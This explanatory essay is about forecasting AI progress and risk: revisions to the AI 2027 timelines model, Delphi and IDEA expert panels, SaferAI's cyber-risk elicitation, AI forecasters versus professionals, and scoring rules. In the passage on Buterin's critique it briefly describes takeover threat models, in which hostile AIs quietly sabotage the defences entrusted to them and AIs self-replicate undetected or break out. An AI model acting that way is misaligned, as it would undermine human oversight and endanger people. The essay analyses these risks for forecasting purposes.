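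The group replaced the model in December. With Lifland's central settings, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the five-year delay came from expecting AI to help less before coding is fully automated. The old model had not accounted for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much intermediate systems would help. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments need added about another. Changes to other settings, mostly about time horizons, added the last year.

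When titotal criticized these speed-ups, Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had no time to look closely at the criticism and that the assumed effect seemed reasonable. That assumption later required the largest correction. Lifland's own median had been 2030 from the start, later than the model's December 2028, because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes.

The group kept the accelerating curve. Kokotajlo calculated that switching to steady doublings would move his date for an Automated Coder, the group's newer coding milestone, from 2029 to 2034. But if he also assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every four months, as they had recently, the date was 2030. So someone who rejects the curve can still expect automated coding soon if they believe the recent pace will last.

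### Attackers with new tools and defenders without them

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted the timeline for the sake of argument but disputed the ending, in which AI wipes out humanity. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) quotes his essay and answers it point by point. Buterin objects that the story gives attackers extraordinary technology while everyone else's defences stay much as they are. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He also finds it implausible that nobody would by then have a wearable device that makes and injects treatments for new infections. He thinks an engineered disease would still be extremely dangerous, but unlikely to kill everyone cleanly.

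This objection is hard to dismiss because it uses the scenario's own assumptions. Buterin needs to show only that defenders would have the same capabilities, not that any of them is impossible.

Kokotajlo concedes that events would probably be messier than the story, which he and his colleagues kept simple partly to save words. He also accepts that a friendly rival AI could block any particular attack if it had time to prepare, but he replies that the scenario has no such rival. In it, the leading AI systems are all hostile, and companies and governments trust them to develop the defences. The systems can fund impressive safety projects while neglecting the few that would stop them, and no one will be sure enough why this is happening to take action. He thinks a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose, since the stronger one could invent an attack the defenders had not considered.

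The dispute is therefore about who controls the technology. Kokotajlo says he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was rapidly improving itself, and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He doubts the second condition would be met, because making an AI trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than three months.

The first condition looked better in early 2026 than in the scenario, which puts OpenBrain's competitors 3–9 months behind. The project's own review of 2025 put the real gap at 0–2 months. But even a short gap may become harmful. At the pace the scenario reaches in September 2027, the leader does 50 months of ordinary algorithmic research each month, so a company two months behind would be missing more than eight years of progress.

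Tom Davidson, who has built models of how fast AI could advance, replied to Kokotajlo that physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, both for defenders and for an AI planning a takeover. A friendly AI that arrived six months late might therefore still be in time. His point also casts doubt on the scenario's factories of 2030, because the story allows only about two years to get from superintelligence to an industry that can reshape the landscape.

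Kokotajlo's argument about unforeseen attacks is a partial answer, because an AI that can win by sabotage or persuasion does not have to wait for factories. Lifland answers more directly in the December model's notes. He agrees that automating hardware production and the wider economy takes longer than automating software research, but thinks a year might be enough to make a substantial difference. That judgment depends on construction times, machine tools and power supplies, so engineers who build factories are best placed to test it.

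### How the early dates compared with events

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) rates the pace of progress on each of 15 numerical predictions, with 100% meaning that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. In February the overall figure was about 65%, but weighting all 15 predictions equally, including the seven about computing power, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the post saying that newer data pointed to about 75%.

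The clearest miss among AI 2027's capability predictions was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on fixing faults in real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The prediction for time horizons was more accurate. By early 2026, they were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace in the mistaken graph that titotal had criticised. Anyone relying on the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule.

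The hacking claim looked partly right in February, when the project judged AI very useful to human hackers but was unsure what it could do alone. The July 2026 break-outs and hacks by AI systems are stronger evidence of independent skill, but they do not show that a system could keep copying itself onto new servers for weeks without detection, as Agent-2 might. On biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the official risk levels of their models. This shows that the companies took the possibility seriously, but it does not show how much a novice would gain.

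AI 2027's predictions about AI's effects varied in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, even though progress on the software test was slow. The company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The least accurate prediction was that AI would speed up AI research, which is the effect that matters most to the plot. The AI Futures Project explains that its estimate of the speedup for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Its corrected estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

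According to Anthropic's index for August 2026, Claude was leading only about a quarter of the company's AI research. In AI 2027, every OpenBrain researcher is managing a team of AIs by January 2027. The index doesn't measure how much faster research was going, so it doesn't prove that reality was behind the scenario, but catching up to the scenario would require a lot of change in five months.

Independent comparisons were somewhat more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027* put progress about one month behind the story in autumn 2025. That is about 83% of the predicted pace over six months, although few of the difficult predictions had come due by then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of events rather than focusing on the scenario. Most groups had expected too little progress, superforecasters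 most of all, and only the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. A scenario is too optimistic in the same way if events move at 75% of its predicted pace.

The scenario's next markers are for the end of 2026, when the leading company is earning at a rate of $55 billion a year, is valued at $2.5 trillion, and has AI making its software research 1.9 times as fast. The earnings and valuation are easy to check. Time horizons are less decisive because the target depends on which forecasting model is used. To be on schedule, AI needs an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks according to the old model, and about a year according to a version of the new one. A result of three months could therefore be called ahead of schedule or well behind it.

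### Forecasts moved later, then part of the way back

The December model also changed what happens after AI can do all AI research, which titotal had not examined. In the original forecast, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so, as with the 40-month curve, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. The new model has a separate component for research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In its central case, if only taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, and growth would keep slowing unless more computing power or other improvements sustained it. The project still found accelerating doublings in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they were at least as fast as in the original.

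In response to new evidence, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. Correcting the errors that critics found had moved the model's dates by years, but by the summer of 2026 Kokotajlo expected automated coding only about a year later than in the AI 2027 scenario.

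By then the group had also found another way to forecast it. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that people strongly disagree about the accelerating curve, which leads to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the forecasters estimate how long that gain takes to double. After one doubling, programmers work twice as fast as without AI, and after two, three times as fast. This method avoids guessing how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to do, but it requires good measurements of the speed-up. One of the few available at the start of the year was a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate was a twofold speed-up.

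No one can yet test the claims about August 2027 onwards, because they concern machines that do not exist. The project doubts that even the evidence available at the end of 2026 will show whether AI's rapid self-improvement will begin in 2027. One part of the argument with Buterin could be tested sooner. Davidson suggested asking an AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and having human experts draw up their own list separately. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts had, the omission would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubts that a company's staff would agree on what the omission meant. They would find it easier to agree if they had already run the comparison on earlier models and knew how often an AI misses a good idea by mistake.

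## How does a Delphi panel judge what AI can do?

Many of the numbers that critics disputed in *AI 2027*, such as the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, were individual forecasters' guesses. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect such estimates from experts and combine them. A common version is the Delphi panel, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds.

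### Answer alone, compare, answer again

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz explain in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), every expert starts with the same briefing material. In the first round, each expert works alone and gives a probability with written reasons. A facilitator then removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the group's agreements, its disagreements and the reasons behind the most unusual estimates. In the next round, the experts can keep or change their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle.

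Suppose a panel is estimating the chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI system will be able to complete a month-long software project without help. Four panellists answer about 60% and one answers 15%. The summary shows that the low estimate comes from someone who has watched AI systems lose track of a client's changing requirements, while the other four pictured a project with fixed requirements. Most of the gap may disappear once the organiser specifies the kind of project. Any remaining gap is more likely to be a real disagreement about AI.

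Panellists answer anonymously because people in a meeting tend to defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. Anonymity also lets them change their minds without embarrassment. Their written reasons can be more useful to a scenario's author than the final number, since they show which step a sceptic thinks will fail.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a variant that lets experts talk to one another. Experts study the question and answer it alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then answer again alone. The organiser combines the second set of answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. Organisers often weight all experts equally, though some give more weight to those who did well on test questions.

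Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA's four-part question to reduce overconfidence. For each quantity, an expert gives:

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- a best guess
- their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

An expert might answer 10%, 40%, 20% and "80% confident". Readers often misread a range given without a confidence level. Two experts can both give a range of 10% to 40%, but if one is 90% confident in it and the other only 50%, the second is much less certain than the range alone suggests.

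### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 272 experts in 37 countries. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

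For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In later rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them.

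Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The definition covers more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to things that are hard to count, so a risk can be catastrophic without killing anyone. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, gives the collapse of democratic norms as an example of civilisation-scale harm.

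The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Even the higher threshold may be easier to reach than it sounds, because a panellist who added up losses over all five years would call a risk catastrophic at a little over $20 billion a year. The change also left a gap in the scale. "Severe" losses stop at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss doesn't fit any level.

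One disaster could count under several of the 18 risks, so the panel's results do not imply that some catastrophe is likely. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they overlapped almost completely, it could be little more than the 21.5% that the panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for this combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one.

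An average can also hide disagreement. A panel's average would be 21.5% if everyone answered about that, or if eight out of ten people answered 5% and the other two answered 87.5%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts still disagreed after three rounds of feedback, most sharply about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and AI that pursues unintended goals.

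The panel may also be biased towards concern. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated the risks they had chosen to work on. Most had no tested record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all of this, but chose specialists because comparing 24 technical risks requires knowledge that generalists lack.

### Why "dangerous capabilities" is too broad to test

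"Dangerous capabilities" tied for the highest average severity in the study, and it seems like the category that should matter most to scenario writers. It includes deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, hacking, AI development, self-proliferation and "situational awareness" (roughly, an AI system's knowledge of its own circumstances). The harm can come from criminals, an AI system with the wrong goals, or an accident.

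The rating for this category does not judge any single capability claim. It combines the chance that any of eight or so capabilities will appear with the chance that somebody or something will use one to cause a catastrophe. Consider two imaginary panellists:

| | Chance that the capability appears by 2030 | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
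| Panellist B | 20% | 90% | 18% |

A and B both give a rating of 18%, but for different reasons. A expects very capable AI and trusts society to cope with it, while B doubts that such AI is coming but thinks it would be disastrous. Someone writing a scenario couldn't learn from either rating whether AI could copy itself across the internet by 2028.

The second set of ratings shows the same mixture. With pragmatic mitigations, the average for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The description of the mitigations was deliberately brief, so experts probably had different policies in mind. Some may have imagined governments stopping companies from building certain systems, and others may have imagined better defences against those systems.

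The study helps with choosing what to ask next. One panellist argued that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict because they emerge as AI systems grow. An author could follow this up by asking a smaller panel, for example, whether a specific skill will appear in the next generation of models without anyone training for it.

### From a test score to an expected loss

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, asks experts much narrower questions. It starts from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and asks what a given score would mean for one step of a harmful event.

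Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a Delphi panel as a two-hour online workshop. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 cybersecurity puzzles whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They chose five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts imagined an AI model that could reliably solve it but nothing harder. They then estimated how likely a criminal group with that model would be to create working malicious software, one step in an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had already estimated the chance without AI at 25%.

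For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. They estimated that the models available at the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

The experts judge only how much a given level of AI capability would help an attacker. They do not have to predict when AI will reach that level, because anyone with access to a model can measure which puzzles it solves. When a new model appears, readers can use its score to look up an estimate the experts have already made. This stops working once models can solve every puzzle, because the experts did not estimate what an even stronger model could do.

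The judgment is difficult, and the experts in the workshop differed widely. One reason may be that puzzles only partly represent an attacker's work. Experts who think that solving hard puzzles shows general skill will expect a larger effect than those who think it shows only skill at puzzles. The estimates assume that the criminals have full use of the model, so they leave out any safeguards that would stop it from helping.

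To get from one step to a whole risk, Murray and colleagues estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a success causes. They then combine the answers. The simplest possible version looks like this:

> **Illustration, with invented numbers**
> Attackers make 100 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $2 million.
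> Without AI, 5% succeed: 100 × 0.05 × $2 million = $10 million expected loss a year.
> With AI, 10% succeed: 100 × 0.10 × $2 million = $20 million expected loss a year.

Suppose some panellists think the success rate with AI would be 6% and others think 15%. The expected loss then ranges from $12 million to $30 million. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, the $20 million would become $40 million. The organiser can see from this arithmetic which disagreement affects the result most, and therefore where more evidence would help.

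The real models contain dozens of uncertain quantities, so a computer repeats the calculation many times with different values drawn from the experts' ranges. In each run, it takes all the values from the same expert. Otherwise it might take the number of attackers from an expert who expects many incompetent ones and their skill level from an expert who expects a few skilled ones. It would then model many skilled attackers, which neither expert expects.

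Dividing an attack into more steps makes each step easier to estimate, but the list of steps will leave out some ways an attacker could succeed. An expert asked about the whole attack might have allowed for these. Experts may also imagine different methods for the same step, which makes their estimates incompatible. Murray and colleagues avoid splitting a step when good data already exist for its overall outcome.

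To check whether one cybersecurity expert was paying attention, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent for review, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is a good sign, but it shows only that a specialist can recognise a wrong probability, which is easier than making an accurate estimate.

The method is weakest for the outcomes that matter most in takeover scenarios. Murray and colleagues say it probably underestimates risks in which a few enormous losses account for most of the harm. They also treat the number of attackers as independent of the success rate, although easy successes would presumably attract more attackers. Loss of control over AI also has no AI-free baseline.

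### Replacing the panellists with AI

Because these panels take so much of the experts' time, researchers have tried using language models as panellists. In Scalable Delphi (February 2026), Lorenz and Fritz give one model five roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and have it answer separately in each. The model also acts as the facilitator and summarises the answers before the next round.

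Lorenz and Fritz first tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. The simulated experts saw how often several AI agents had succeeded on a cybersecurity benchmark and estimated the success rate of one more agent. Across three benchmarks, the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results, where 1 is a perfect match. Their average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for simply predicting the average of the other agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates lost most of their accuracy, which suggests that the simulated experts were using knowledge about particular models.

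The researchers then repeated SaferAI's workshop with simulated panels. The original experts had worked in two groups, whose estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one group by only 5.0 points, while the Claude Opus 4.1 panel differed from the same group by 12.8 points and gave higher estimates of the risk. Because the two expert groups were so far apart, the GPT-5.1 panel must have differed from the other group by at least 11.6 points. A simulated panel can therefore closely resemble one set of specialists, but the resemblance isn't evidence that those specialists were right.

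The human and simulated panels agreed less when the questions went further beyond the available data. In a study of ransomware, they gave similar probabilities but different estimates of the number of attackers. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated panels' central estimate for 2050 under high warming was about 65 millimetres, compared with the human experts' 120.

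An ambiguous question is much easier to fix with a simulated panel than with a human one, which would have to be reconvened. According to the briefing for the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started by multiplying the two numbers, which gives $165,000. The researchers found the error in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, and the gap mostly closed.

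Simulated panels are worse at showing how uncertain an answer is. In the ransomware study, different roles played by the same model gave first-round estimates 2.4 percentage points apart, and the difference shrank to 0.5 after they saw the summary. Different models playing the same role started 4.8 points apart and were still 4.4 apart afterward. Five roles therefore provide much less variety than five people would, and their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the gap between models.

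### AI forecasters and the professionals

Forecasting public events is a stricter test than comparison with a human panel, because the outcome eventually shows who was right. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the AI systems don't see the professionals' answers. It compares the combined forecasts of the ten best AI systems with those of the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

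| Season | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in both 2026 seasons was too small to distinguish from luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far below a team of the ten best systems, so a large panel with many weak members can do worse than a small strong one.

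The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters to clients, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It cites the professionals' large lead at Metaculus, which lasted through the middle of 2025, but that lead had almost disappeared by 2026. Its other objection, that success on Metaculus's short-term questions supports only limited conclusions, is still a good one.

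A typical question in the spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Forecasters could look up deliveries from earlier quarters, and the answer was known within months. A question about whether AI could take over a country's military has no earlier cases to look up and may never get a clear answer.

Risk models also depend on conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. SaferAI asks for one in its question about how likely an attack step is to succeed if a model can solve a certain puzzle. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is working on a new test.

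Forecasters also struggle to predict AI progress. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A good record on elections and car sales is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster, human or AI, can predict when a dangerous capability will arrive.

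### Pressure to agree, and too few people to ask

Even people who build these risk models accept that the methods are immature. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and its co-authors include several SaferAI researchers, who use the method themselves. It finds no consensus on what the "state of the art" in AI risk modelling is, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells companies to use it. It also lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists as one obstacle. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

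One objection to Delphi panels is that they pressure panellists to agree. A panellist who sees that everyone else answered 60% may move towards 60% without hearing a good argument for it, even though a lone dissenter may be the only one who is right. Lorenz and Fritz found some evidence for this worry in the human ransomware panel. The spread of the experts' estimates fell by about a quarter between rounds, but their written reasons seldom mentioned the group's average, so the record doesn't show whether arguments or the average changed their minds.

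The IDEA protocol partly answers the objection, since Murray and colleagues did not ask their experts to reach a consensus and the experts remained far apart. The MIT panel also still disagreed about catastrophe after three rounds. But neither result shows that the experts who changed their answers did so for good reasons. Publishing the first-round answers next to the final ones would let readers see how much the feedback mattered. Reporting who dropped out would also help, because a panel can appear to converge when the dissenters leave.

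The shortage of suitable experts is harder to fix. SaferAI's workshop needed people who understood both AI and cybersecurity. The organisers invited 20, but only seven answered every question. They also discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. With so few people, one unusual view can shift the average considerably.

Murray and colleagues try to compensate by giving specialists well-defined questions, background data and practice at estimating probabilities. They also bring in superforecasters to probe the specialists' reasons. These steps can improve how people turn their knowledge into probabilities, but they don't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. Even excellent hackers and forecasters may not know what an unreleased model can do.

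The third difficulty is that Delphi studies take a lot of time and money. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The American nuclear regulator once used several hundred experts over several years to assess five power plants. SaferAI's full method takes up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single risk model.

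Delay is a particular problem with AI. The MIT panel gave its first answers in September 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. If time horizons double every four months, the tasks AI systems can complete would have become nearly five times as long between those dates. Estimates tied to a benchmark score stay useful longer than estimates tied to a date, because they describe what would follow from a capability whenever it arrives.

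Simulated panels are fast and cheap, but relying on them alone would mean trusting AI systems to judge the dangers of AI. It would be more cautious for the organiser to use a simulated panel to find the few estimates that most affect the result, then ask human specialists to make those estimates. If the specialists' answers differed greatly from the panel's, the organiser would have reason to distrust the rest of the simulated estimates.

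## How do forecasting tournaments question superforecasters and specialists?

Most members of the MIT panel had no tested record as forecasters. Forecasting tournaments produce such records. The organisers ask many people the same precisely worded questions and score their forecasts once the outcomes are known. This works well for next year's elections but is much harder for a claim about AI in 2100, so organisers have had to find other ways to reward careful answers.

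### How superforecasters earn the title

The name "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began funding in 2011. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to qualify. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one of the tournament's years. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and the company that runs it added them to the pool. Later research found that the group kept its lead over several years of geopolitical questions, which suggests that its accuracy was not just luck.

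Those questions covered topics such as Spanish bond yields during the Greek debt crisis and casualties from naval clashes in the South China Sea. The organisers needed questions that would resolve soon, because they could not identify the best forecasters until they knew what had happened. Forecasters also learn more from a mistake if they discover it in six months rather than 30 years. The resulting record covers forecasts up to about two years ahead.

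### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Tournaments often score a yes-or-no question with the Brier score:

> Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will release a new model by June. If the company does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

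Squaring the error removes the incentive to exaggerate. The next table shows how the average score a forecaster should expect depends on the probability she reports, if she believes an event has a 70% chance.

| Forecast she submits | Expected Brier score | Expected error without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Because errors are squared, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely does best by reporting 70%, whereas without squaring she would do best by claiming to be certain. If she believes the probability is *p* and reports *f*, her expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. She can't change the second part, and the first is zero only when she reports what she believes. Prizes can undo this incentive if only the top few of several hundred entrants win money, because an entrant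 may then do better to exaggerate and hope to be lucky.

The Brier score also gives forecasters little incentive to report accurately the small probabilities that matter in takeover scenarios. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely but reports 90% should expect to lose 0.04 points. One who believes 3% but reports 0.4% should expect to lose about 0.0007 points, roughly 60 times less, despite understating the risk by a factor of more than seven.

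### Paying people to predict each other

A tournament can't score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecasters. Some questions will never have an answer, such as what would have happened under a law that nobody passed. Nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers. The organisers recruit people with good records, divide them into two separate teams, and pay each person more the closer their forecast comes to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

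They illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The three win a prize only if their answers all match. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers wins if all three choose it, including the lazy one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, they can match her only by doing it themselves.

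The second assumption is doubtful for AI catastrophe, since people who have studied it carefully still reach very different figures.

The main objection to the method is that it can reward conformity. A forecaster who thinks the other team is wrong scores higher by predicting its mistaken forecast than by giving the forecast they believe is right. Karger and colleagues reply that there is little reason to expect bias from people with strong records. They also consider a forecaster who has read an obscure article in a foreign language and may ignore it because the other team won't have seen it. If each of 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it.

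That reply is much weaker when the information is confidential. Suppose a researcher has worked with an unreleased AI model, and each person on the other team has a 0.1% chance of learning what it can do. The chance that none of them learns is then about 95%. Even if one of them found out, that person would have to persuade enough teammates to shift the team's median. The method therefore gives company insiders the least reason to use information that only they have.

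In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the idea with questions about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, all due to resolve by the end of the month. They randomly divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups. One competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win them only by lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a scale where lower is better and zero is the lottery group's average. It also includes 17 superforecasters, who competed on accuracy.

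| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two competing groups' central forecasts did not differ significantly in accuracy, and both were more accurate than the lottery group's. When the researchers scored the full range, rewarding accuracy directly had a small advantage. The two competing groups spent about the same time on the survey.

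This is good evidence that people will work to predict a well-informed panel, but poor evidence about conformity. Anyone could look up recent oil prices, and the superforecasters were good at these questions, so predicting their answers was almost the same task as predicting the correct ones. To test the objection, researchers would need questions on which most of the panel was wrong and a few people had good reason to know it.

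### Four months of argument in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute used a version of the method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers, but reports in the same post that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.

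The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The institute paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

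For dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The reciprocal score depended on their predictions about the two groups. This reduces the pressure to conform, because a dissenter can state an unusual view and still score well by predicting the majority view. But the score gives the dissenter no direct reason to work hard on their own forecast.

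These were the median forecasts for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe:** superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| **Catastrophe:** AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| **Extinction:** superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| **Extinction:** AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people. Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The MIT panel's much higher figures are not comparable because it defined catastrophe far more broadly.

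The medians are now mainly of historical interest, because participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer panel of experts gave the same kind of catastrophe a median chance of 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

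Debate hardly narrowed the gap between the groups. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that few minds changed even among the most active participants.

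The format may partly explain the tournament's failure to persuade participants. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for most feedback, by which time the details had faded, and feeling no connection with a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements, because written comments seemed inadequate for such complicated subjects. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore strong evidence that months of written exchanges can fail to persuade people, but weaker evidence that a long conversation between two well-matched opponents would also fail.

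In both groups, the people with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted others' forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median estimate of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. The lower estimates deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. Hadshar reports some evidence of this link for short-range forecasts, but it is unclear whether it holds for distant ones.

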